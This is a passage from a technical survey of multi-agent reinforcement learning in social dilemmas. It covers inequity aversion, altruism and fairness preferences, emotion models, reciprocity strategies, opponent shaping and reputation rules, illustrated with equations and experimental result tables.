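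In the donation game, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 3 ahead of its partner, so its utility is 2 − 3β, compared with 1 for cooperating. Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore better if β is above 1/3. Cooperating with a defector yields −1 − 3α, which is always worse than the 0 from mutual defection. Inequity aversion can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but unlike a strong guilt penalty, it does not make an agent cooperate with a known defector.

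A dislike of being behind also makes an agent more cautious. With β at 0.5 and α at 0, the agent cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. Raising α to 0.5 increases the required probability to 5/6. So envy only makes cooperation harder in a single round, and it can help only if the agent can act on it, such as through punishment.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In a Markov game, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at one moment says little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues gave every agent a running total *e* that it updates at each step:

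*e* ← κ*e* + *r*

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade. The agents could see everyone's totals, and the inequity penalty compared these totals instead of single rewards. Agents could also fine each other with a beam.

| Game, with five agents | Dislike of being ahead (β) | Dislike of being behind (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, with two agents consistently cleaning | No improvement |
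| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for others. The agent soon learns this by trial and error. Envy does not guide agents toward cleaning in this way, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning any more attractive.

Harvest requires agents to leave apples unpicked. An agent's lead over others depends on the arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so the β penalty is a noisy signal of when to hold back. An envious agent, however, has a reason to fine whichever agent is taking the most, so the fine is applied when and where the overharvesting happens.

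Much of the benefit comes from the penalties being immediate. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the improvements disappeared. The harm from overharvesting or neglecting the river comes much later than the apples, and a learner has trouble connecting the two. With an immediate penalty, it can learn to avoid the harm without making that connection.

Both solutions have drawbacks. In Harvest, envious agents lost a large part of the group's earnings to fines. In Cleanup, most of the group had to dislike being ahead, because a free rider could eat the apples that others' cleaning produced. These agents are easy to exploit, because the β term gives them no reason to object when they fall behind.

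### Estimating rewards instead of observing them

A simulation can show every agent what the others earn, but real partners would rarely reveal this. The agents that Mohamed and colleagues introduced in October 2026 instead apply a model of their own reward to what they see others do, to estimate what they would have earned in the others' place. Each agent adds these estimates to running totals like those above and uses the totals in a social preference, such as inequity aversion.

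An optional look-ahead also counts the reward each agent is likely to receive next. Without it, an agent cleaning the river appears to be doing badly even though apples are about to grow for it.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried a simple benevolent preference, under which an agent gains when the others' average total reward rises. They added the social preference either to the reward or directly to the policy update, where it changes how much credit each action gets. The table shows averages over eight training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

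| Agents | Cleanup: group's return | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group's return | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish PPO | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards in the policy update | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |

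In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents earned more with estimated rewards than with true rewards, probably because only the agents using estimates had look-ahead. Look-ahead doubled their return, so without it they would have earned roughly 680, less than the 964 earned by the agents with true rewards. The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples, but two of the five did nearly all the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A high group return can therefore hide severe exploitation.

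In Harvest, the result for inequity aversion with true rewards conflicts with the 2018 finding. The agents harvested little and fined each other, and each fine took 50 from the target's reward and 1 from that of the agent that fired. The average reward was −1,935, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,576, so a few disastrous runs may explain it. Even so, combining envy with heavy fines is a risky way to protect a shared resource. Inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards earned 271, but this is not good evidence for inequity aversion because agents that only rescaled their own rewards earned 302.

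The third game, Escape Room, has five agents, and at least three must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and each agent at the open door gets 10, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents earned about 0. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with both true and estimated rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. When Mohamed and colleagues had each agent track its past earnings and discount its own gains whenever it had been ahead, the agents shared the lever-pulling, though the total fell to 13.1.

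The method still requires access to other agents' observations and actions during training, and it works best when all agents value the same things. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the rest, the agents kept cooperating but did not divide the apples according to how much each valued them. Limiting the agents' view to a 15-by-15 window caused more trouble. The look-ahead estimates of how well off others were became inaccurate, and inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update continued to cooperate.

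### Combining altruism with fairness

An altruistic agent values others' earnings, while a fair one values equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both into one formula. They prepared the manuscript for a 2022 conference but posted it in July 2026, so its comparisons are with older methods. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is:

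*u* = (*s* · *R*ₒwn^ρ + (1 − *s*) · *R*ₒther^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *s* is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum with no concern for equality, although the paper's text places this case at ρ = 0. Lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns. The next table applies the formula to 20 apples, with *s* at 0.3, the value used in the main experiments.

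| Apples for the agent and its partner | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 and 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0 and 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

Without fairness, this agent would do best by leaving every apple to its partner. With ρ at 0.2, it still prefers its partner to have more, but an equal split is better than giving everything away.

Hughes and colleagues compare rewards that agents have already received. Wei and colleagues instead use each agent's return from the current step onwards, so an agent gets credit for cleaning that will feed its partner later.

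They first tested pairs of agents in a difficult version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Agents | Group reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Common reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for inequity aversion. Ten runs are too few to distinguish that difference from chance. In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step and those with inequity aversion earned 0.43, but each method had only one training seed.

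Wei and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and found that altruism and fairness had different effects. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more fairness led agents to divide the work and the apples more evenly but not to clean more in total. In Harvest, altruism stopped agents from depleting the apples, and fairness made little difference because even selfish agents earned nearly equal amounts.

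All of these agents trained with partners that had the same preferences, and they tended not to punish free riders. The formula suggests that a selfish partner could exploit them. An outcome where the agent gets 0 apples and its partner gets 20 is worth 3.4 to the agent, while one where neither gets any is worth 0, so the agent would rather keep working for a partner that takes everything than let both go without.

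### Emotion as an internal state

Some designs insert an emotional state between events and the agent's response. They often draw on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises when someone judges an event against their own goals. In *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas*, Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013) had agents appraise social fairness and their own wellbeing, and used the resulting emotion as a reward. An agent that exploits its partner does well on wellbeing and badly on fairness, so the rule for combining the two determines whether exploitation is rewarded. Yu and colleagues found that different rules led to different behaviour, and that cooperation emerged only under some conditions.

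In *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) split the agent into a cognitive layer and an emotional layer and studied social dilemmas in which agents interact with their neighbours. Network structure and differences between agents significantly affected what the agents learned, and some settings produced high levels of cooperation. Network structure had a similarly large influence in the evolutionary models of guilt, so results from one network are a poor guide to results from another.

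In both of these designs, the emotion acts through the reward, but an emotion can also change the learning process itself. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which an emotional state affects which memories an agent keeps, what it attends to, or how much it explores. *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning* (Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues) adds a mood to Sarsa, an algorithm that updates the value of an action using its reward and the value of the next action taken. The self-interested agents in that study learned to cooperate in social dilemmas without punishments or other outside incentives.

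It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation comes from mood. Feehan and Fatima point out that most such experiments used agents that moved around, so the pattern of meetings between agents could also have affected the results. *Approaching realism in social dilemmas* calls the research on artificial mood "fairly preliminary".

An emotional state can also be a compact memory of how a partner has behaved. *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, by Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, simulates a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents change their behaviour when gratitude or anger reaches a threshold, without consulting payoffs or past moves. But if every defection adds to an agent's anger, its anger level is itself a record of past moves, and an agent that stops cooperating when that level gets too high is practising a form of direct reciprocity.

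### People playing against agents that display emotion

An agent's displayed emotion can affect its partner even if the agent's strategy stays the same. *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019) tested this with 117 people, who each played 25 rounds against a virtual woman named Aria. In each round, both players chose between giving two coins to the other player and taking one for themselves. This is the donation game with 1 added to every payoff. Participants also picked an emoji to show how they felt, and their bonus depended on how many coins they earned.

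Aria always played tit-for-two-tats, which means that it took a coin only after the participant had done so twice in a row. Only the displays differed between the three groups:

- In one group, Aria's face and speech followed appraisal rules. If a participant who had been giving suddenly took a coin, for example, the rules produced emotions such as disappointment and anger. If the participant showed regret, hope replaced fear and the anger disappeared.
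- In another, Aria displayed emotions at random.
- In the third, Aria showed no emotion and said nothing.

Participants cooperated in about 3.7 more rounds with the appraisal-based Aria than with the random one, a difference that was just significant (*p* < 0.05). They did not cooperate significantly more with the appraisal-based Aria than with the emotionless one. Random displays may therefore have discouraged cooperation, and the experiment does not establish that appraisal-based displays are better than none.

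It also provides little evidence about displays of guilt. Aria never defected first, so it rarely had anything to regret. Participants' regret after a single defection didn't affect Aria's next move, because Aria would have given anyway. However, Ghafurian and colleagues cite earlier work on guilt in which people's expectations of how someone would behave matched appraisal theory, whether they saw a guilty face or read a description of the emotion.

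In *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making* (2012), Celso de Melo and colleagues reported two experiments on what emotional displays convey and how people extract that information. The experiments followed an earlier model that took displays into account and had proved more accurate than one that used only the outcome of the dilemma. The researchers proposed that people reverse the appraisal process. If emotions arise from judging events against goals, an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can infer the goal. A partner that smiles after mutual cooperation probably values cooperation, while smiling after exploiting someone suggests the opposite.

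### What makes a display informative

The calculation used earlier to infer goals from movements also applies to emotions. A display changes an observer's belief only if some kinds of partner are more likely to produce it than others, so a random display has no effect. In the 40/30/20/0 Stag Hunt, an agent that initially thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or trap hare must raise that estimate above 2/3 before hunting stag becomes its better choice. A display can do this only if stag hunters are more than twice as likely as hare trappers to show it.

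A hare trapper also benefits from appearing friendly, and it can fake a costless display as easily as a costless apology. One remedy is to make the display costly, as with apologies, and another is to make the underlying state visible. Li and colleagues argue that emotional states improve trust only when people can observe them, for example through logs made at the time of each decision and expressions that match the system's behaviour.

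Displayed disappointment could be especially useful to a guilt-averse agent. ToMAGA has to estimate what its partner expected, and an honest display of disappointment shows that the partner expected more than it received. The agent could use this to correct its estimate of φ. However, a selfish partner could exaggerate its disappointment to make the agent feel guiltier and cooperate more.

Few studies have examined artificial agents that learn both to display emotions and to interpret them. In the related *Noe* study by Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), agents that considered emotional responses to keeping or breaking a social norm when deciding whether to comply did so more often. But the designers had built emotion into the agents' reasoning, so the result does not show whether selfish learners would develop honest displays of their own. Using Ghafurian's three conditions as a template, researchers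 could test this by training agents with displays tied to their internal states, with random displays and with none, then comparing the rewards they earn from the environment. Including partners that gain by faking would test whether the displays remain informative.

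## Reciprocity with agents that cooperate only with cooperators

An agent that uses direct reciprocity responds only to what its partner does, so a faked apology or display of guilt cannot fool it. A guilt penalty lowers an agent's own reward for defecting, while reciprocity discourages defection without changing rewards, because a partner that defects loses the agent's later cooperation.

### How patient the players must be

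Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, while grim trigger defects in every round after its partner first defects. Against either strategy, defecting raises an agent's immediate payoff but lowers its later payoffs, so its best choice depends on the discount factor δ.

Garrido-Merchán works this out for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that always cooperates with a grim trigger earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

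3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2

Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating one round after its partner does, so an agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. It then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 5/(1 + δ) ≤ 3, that is, if δ ≥ 2/3. The table shows an agent's total earnings against tit-for-tat.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
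|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. In the donation game used earlier, both are 1/2.

Grim trigger punishes defection more harshly than tit-for-tat, so it deters even partners who are less patient, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earn by cooperating.

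The discount factor can therefore determine the outcome of an experiment before any learning takes place. If learners defect at δ = 0.4 and cooperate at δ = 0.6, the difference may be due to the threshold of 1/2 rather than the learning algorithm. At the common setting of δ = 0.99, however, impatience cannot explain a failure to cooperate.

### Why reciprocity needs memory

An agent without memory cannot reciprocate, because in a repeated matrix game it cooperates with some fixed probability *q* in every round, whatever its partner has done. The partner then earns 3*q* a round by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) by defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + *q*. Defecting also does not reduce the partner's later payoffs, because the agent will not react. Both should therefore always defect, which makes mutual defection the only equilibrium between policies without memory.

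An agent only needs to remember its partner's last move to play tit-for-tat. Agents also need memory to reciprocate in Markov games such as the Coin Game, where the current image of the board does not show who took whose coin. An agent that sees only that image cannot respond to a theft.

Memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that agents learn it. Two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, however much they remember, and the learners that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained with one round of memory usually ended up defecting. Many other equilibria exist. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players with enough memory can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than 1, including a lopsided pair such as 4.3 and 1.01. We can therefore infer little about whether two agents cooperate from the fact that they have reached an equilibrium.

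### Reciprocity when no single action is defection

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action, but in a Markov game the same step to the left may be part of stealing or of walking home. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, therefore judges an action by how much the partner gained from it.

1. Before meeting its partner, it learns two policies in self-play. It learns the cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards and the selfish policy from its own reward.
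2. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner does something this policy would not have done, the agent simulates the game forwards from the partner's actual action and from the cooperative one.
3. It adds the partner's estimated gain to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its selfish policy for *k* steps, where *k* is long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

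The next table gives average points per game in the Coin Game. The last column shows how much more a partner earned by cooperating than by grabbing every coin.

| Agent's strategy | With a copy of itself | With a selfish agent | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 33 |
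| Grim trigger on actions | 2 | 2 | −59 |

The grim trigger treated any departure by its partner from its own cooperative policy as defection. Two cooperative agents can take different routes to the same coin, so it started punishing almost immediately, even when paired with a copy of itself. Judging actions by their value avoids this mistake.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it, while those paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat learned to cooperate. The method is demanding, however, because the agent must know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game.

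Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the switch between two policies with a reward for matching the partner. They called an action's effect on the other agent's expected return its niceness. An imitator learns from its environment reward and an extra term:

extra reward = −(own recent niceness − partner's recent niceness)²

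The imitator trains a network on its partner's behaviour and its own rewards to estimate niceness. It then applies the same network to its own behaviour, which makes sense only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In the Coin Game, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other agent's coin and almost zero to taking one's own.

In Cleanup and Harvest, Eccles and colleagues trained one selfish learner alongside four imitators. In Cleanup, the selfish learner began to lead the imitators on regular trips to clean the river, because they would all have copied its neglect. When copies of this learner then trained without imitators, they soon stopped cleaning. Selfish learners therefore needed the imitators to sustain cooperation as well as to start it.

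In the Coin Game, imitators did better than selfish agents but fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had achieved. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a partner learns more easily from an abrupt switch between two distinct policies than from a gradual change in niceness.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, kept the switch but removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent estimates those rewards as if it were in the partner's place. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the return the agent expects in the current state if it does *x* and its partner does *y*. The method has five steps.

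1. The agent predicts its partner's response to each action it might take. One network compresses the partner's recent behaviour into a few numbers, and another turns these, the state and a candidate action into a probability for each response.
2. The agent learns *Q* from its own rewards.
3. It swaps the two positions and computes *Q*(partner's predicted action, own action). This is what the agent would expect to earn if it were the partner.
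4. It trains a cooperative policy to maximise *Q* plus a weight times the swapped value, and a defecting policy to maximise *Q* minus a weight times the swapped value.
5. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner's behaviour has cost it. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the defecting policy for *K* steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

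In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Morri and colleagues used, a lone defector receives a reward of 4, mutual cooperators receive 3 each, mutual defectors receive 1 each, and a lone cooperator receives 0. The table shows the method applied to a single round, with both weights set to 1.

| Agent's action and predicted response | Own value | Swapped value | Cooperative score | Defecting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
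| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For any weight above 1/3, cooperating has the higher cooperative score whatever the partner does. The cooperative policy is therefore as easy to exploit as an agent with very strong guilt, and only the switch protects it.

To update the running total, the agent compares the partner's action with the one its own cooperative policy would have produced in the partner's place. It adds the resulting difference in its own expected value, and the total cannot fall below zero. In the example, each defection against a cooperating agent adds 3, so with a threshold of 5 the second defection triggers punishment. This total measures the agent's loss, which the agent can estimate from its own rewards, rather than the partner's gain, which Lerer and Peysakhovich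 used.

As printed, the training formula for the policies averages *Q* over the partner's actual policy, which the agent is not supposed to know. Anyone rebuilding the method could use the predictions from the first step instead.

Morri and colleagues tested the method on four repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, the Traveller's Dilemma and CleanUp-Lite. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player gains by naming a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. CleanUp-Lite is a two-agent version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid, where agents can also zap each other out of play for five steps.

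In self-play, agents using only the cooperative policy reached the highest possible total in all three matrix games. They also did so when the two players had different payoffs, as long as the payoffs ranked the outcomes in the same order. QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward, did not reach the highest possible total in any of the three games. In CleanUp-Lite, the cooperative agents had the highest total and shared the apples equally.

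A partner that learns to maximize only its own reward is a harder test. The next table shows the two agents' combined reward at the end of training.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | Cooperative policy only, with PPO | Switching agent, with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
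| CleanUp-Lite | – | 14 | 18 | 16 |

Without the switch, the agent received 0.7 of the total of 4.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the PPO agent received the rest. With the switch, both agents cooperated almost all the time, even though they were learning together from scratch. When Morri and colleagues trained the two policies in advance and froze them, the total in the Traveller's Dilemma rose to 19.3.

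The evidence is strong for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where results varied little between runs. It is weaker for the Traveller's Dilemma, where the results of 16.8 and 14 have spreads of 2.9 and 4. In CleanUp-Lite, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they do not show which agent is best. In that game, the switching agent attempted more than five times as many zaps as agents in self-play. Zapping a partner stops it from cleaning, so the punishment hurts both agents.

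The method works only for two players, since with more it would be unclear who had caused a loss and whom to punish. It also requires both players to have the same actions and similar goals. For example, a hunting agent whose reward does not depend on crops cannot learn a farming agent's goals by imagining itself in the farmer's position.

### Punishing a partner that does not respond

The switching agent punishes for the same *K* steps each time, whether or not earlier punishments worked. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that adjusts punishment based on its past results. Agents can reduce a partner's reward by giving up some of their own. After each block of steps, an agent checks whether the partner's defections have fallen. The probability that it punishes the next defection is 1 minus the share of past blocks in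 which punishment failed, so after three failures in five blocks it is 0.4.

In self-play, the adaptive rule made almost no difference. Groups in the Coin Game earned 24.63 with it and 24.62 when agents punished every defection, and results in the other three games were equally close. The rule mattered against partners programmed to always defect, because adaptive agents gradually stopped fining them, while the others kept giving up reward to impose fines that didn't change their partners' behavior.

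Reciprocal Q-Augmentation could use the same record of failures, but the right response depends on the game. In CleanUp-Lite, punishing lowers the agent's own payoff, so it should punish a partner that never changes less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a constant defector is to defect, and the agent loses payoff each time it returns to cooperation. It should make its punishments longer, as Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest for their own agent. In either game, if the agent eventually stops punishing, a partner could exploit this by ignoring the first few fines until they stop.

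### Training that takes account of the partner's learning

The agents described so far respond to a partner's behaviour. An agent can also consider how its behaviour will change what the partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this idea in a method known as LOLA. An ordinary policy-gradient learner improves its return against its partner's current policy. A LOLA learner improves the return it expects after its partner's next update:

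*w*₁ ← *w*₁ + α∇₁*V*₁ + αη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The subscripts mark the agent (1) and its partner (2), and η is the partner's step size. The first added term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. This second term favours reciprocity because a partner that faces tit-for-tat learns to cooperate.

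Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with the 50% expected from picking up coins at random. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour. LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when both agents use LOLA.

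Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, dropped that assumption. Their agent treats many successive games as one long episode, so it can learn by ordinary trial and error how its actions affect its partner's learning. Their explanation of why such agents cooperate begins with extortion.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed split of the gains. In the donation game, suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter averages 1.2 a round and the partner 0.6. If the partner always defects, it gets nothing in the long run, so a partner that learns from its rewards learns to cooperate despite the unequal split.

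Two extorters that both start by cooperating soon stop, and each earns about 5 over a 100-round game. If one of them switched to tit-for-tat, it would earn about 8, and if it switched to always cooperating, it would earn about 60. Each extorter therefore pushes the other towards more cooperation.

### Why varied partners lead to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) that the same pressure can arise without a special learning rule. Their learning agents played 100-round donation games, using recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, and was never told which kind of partner it had. The fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one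 for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Learners trained this way came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard policy-gradient method and with a new method that plans using a learned model of the game. The results held across ten training runs. Learners ended in mutual defection in two further experiments, one in which they trained only against each other and another in which they knew from the start of each game who their partner was.

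Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time with the planning method.

1. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to work out their partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these learned to extort it. The frozen agent adapted to whatever it faced, so the new agent could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms.
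3. When two of these extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then from one game to the next.

Varied partners force an agent to adapt during play. Other learners can influence an agent that adapts, so they have a reason to do that instead of simply defecting. An agent that already knows its partner's identity has no need to adapt, so this incentive disappears.

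The final stage was less reliable with the standard policy-gradient method. Pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. All the experiments used one matrix game and small networks, so they do not show that varied partners would be enough in a game like Cleanup. Still, adding random strategies to the training pool is much simpler than calculating how a partner will learn.

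Agents that cooperate with each other for this reason may still exploit partners that let them. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the 5/3/1/0 Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of the trained agent eventually cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, the agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues reran the matches with the agent fixed at its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The partner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed from match to match, not only on its final policy. In the Coin Game, the network learned nothing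 beyond ordinary policy gradient.

A reciprocal agent should cooperate with every cooperator, so training it only for its own return is not enough. Testing it only against copies of itself would not show whether it cooperates with other cooperators.

The same concern applies to agents that shape what a partner believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the partner's parameters in LOLA's calculation with the partner's beliefs, and computes how the agent's actions will change those beliefs over several steps. The method improved results in some controlled mixed-motive games, but in richer hidden-role games its performance depended on the quality of the agent's value estimates. The reward alone determines whether the agent encourages cooperation, conceals information or confuses its partner.

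## Reputation built from what other agents observe and report

Direct reciprocity works only if partners meet again. In the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if a payoff at the next meeting with the same partner counts at least half as much as a payoff now. The table shows how much that later payoff counts when every round pairs agents at random and the discount factor is 0.99.

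| Agents in the population | Average rounds until the same two meet again | Average weight of a payoff at that meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.09 |

With more than 100 agents, an agent does better by defecting against tit-for-tat players, because the punishment comes too late to matter. Reputation, or indirect reciprocity, removes the delay. If agents know how a partner has treated others, the next agent a defector meets can refuse to cooperate, so the weight on the punishment stays at 0.99 however large the population is. This requires a way for agents to learn about encounters they took no part in, and a rule for judging what happened.

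### Image scoring and stern judging

An assessment rule assigns an agent a new reputation based on its observed action. Some rules depend only on the action, while others also depend on the recipient's reputation.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
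| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Suppose A, B and C help agents with a good reputation and refuse all others, while D never helps. In each encounter, the first agent decides whether to give up 1 so that the second gains 2. All four start with a good reputation.

| Encounter | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| D meets A | D refuses and becomes bad | D refuses and becomes bad |
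| A meets D | A refuses and becomes bad | A refuses and stays good |
| B meets A | B refuses and becomes bad | B helps and stays good |
| C meets B | C refuses and becomes bad | C helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, A loses its good reputation when it refuses to help D, a known defector, and B and then C lose theirs as a result. A could have kept its reputation only by helping D, which would have rewarded D's defection. Under stern judging, only D ends up with a bad reputation.

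*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains why this flaw makes image scoring unstable. Image scoring does not distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, so agents that help everyone can spread, and defectors then exploit them. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules that resist such invasions and found eight, known as the leading eight, which include stern judging and simple standing.

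### When the designer supplies the rule

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning agents would make use of a good reputation rule. Ten agents played 200 randomly matched donation games per episode, and a central observer updated their reputations using the stern judging rule. The agents used Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each action in each situation.

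The agents mostly learned to defect. When the benefit was 5 times the cost, stern judging worked barely better than a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even at a ratio of 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. An evolutionary model with stern judging predicts about 70% cooperation at a ratio of 5.

Reputation turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A good reputation helps an agent only if its partners respond to it. Let *q* be the share of other agents that help good partners and refuse bad ones. If the helper gives up 1 unit of reward and the recipient gains 5, refusing a good partner saves 1 now and loses about 5*q* in the next encounter, so helping is better only when *q* is above about 1/5. Untrained agents treat good and bad partners much alike, so *q* starts near zero, and the agents learn to defect before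 any of them has benefited from a good reputation.

One remedy was to add fixed agents that always helped good partners and refused bad ones. Cooperation rose abruptly once these agents made up 20% of the population. This agrees with the calculation, since two fixed agents in a group of ten are 22% of each learner's possible partners. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, the same calculation gives a required share of about half.

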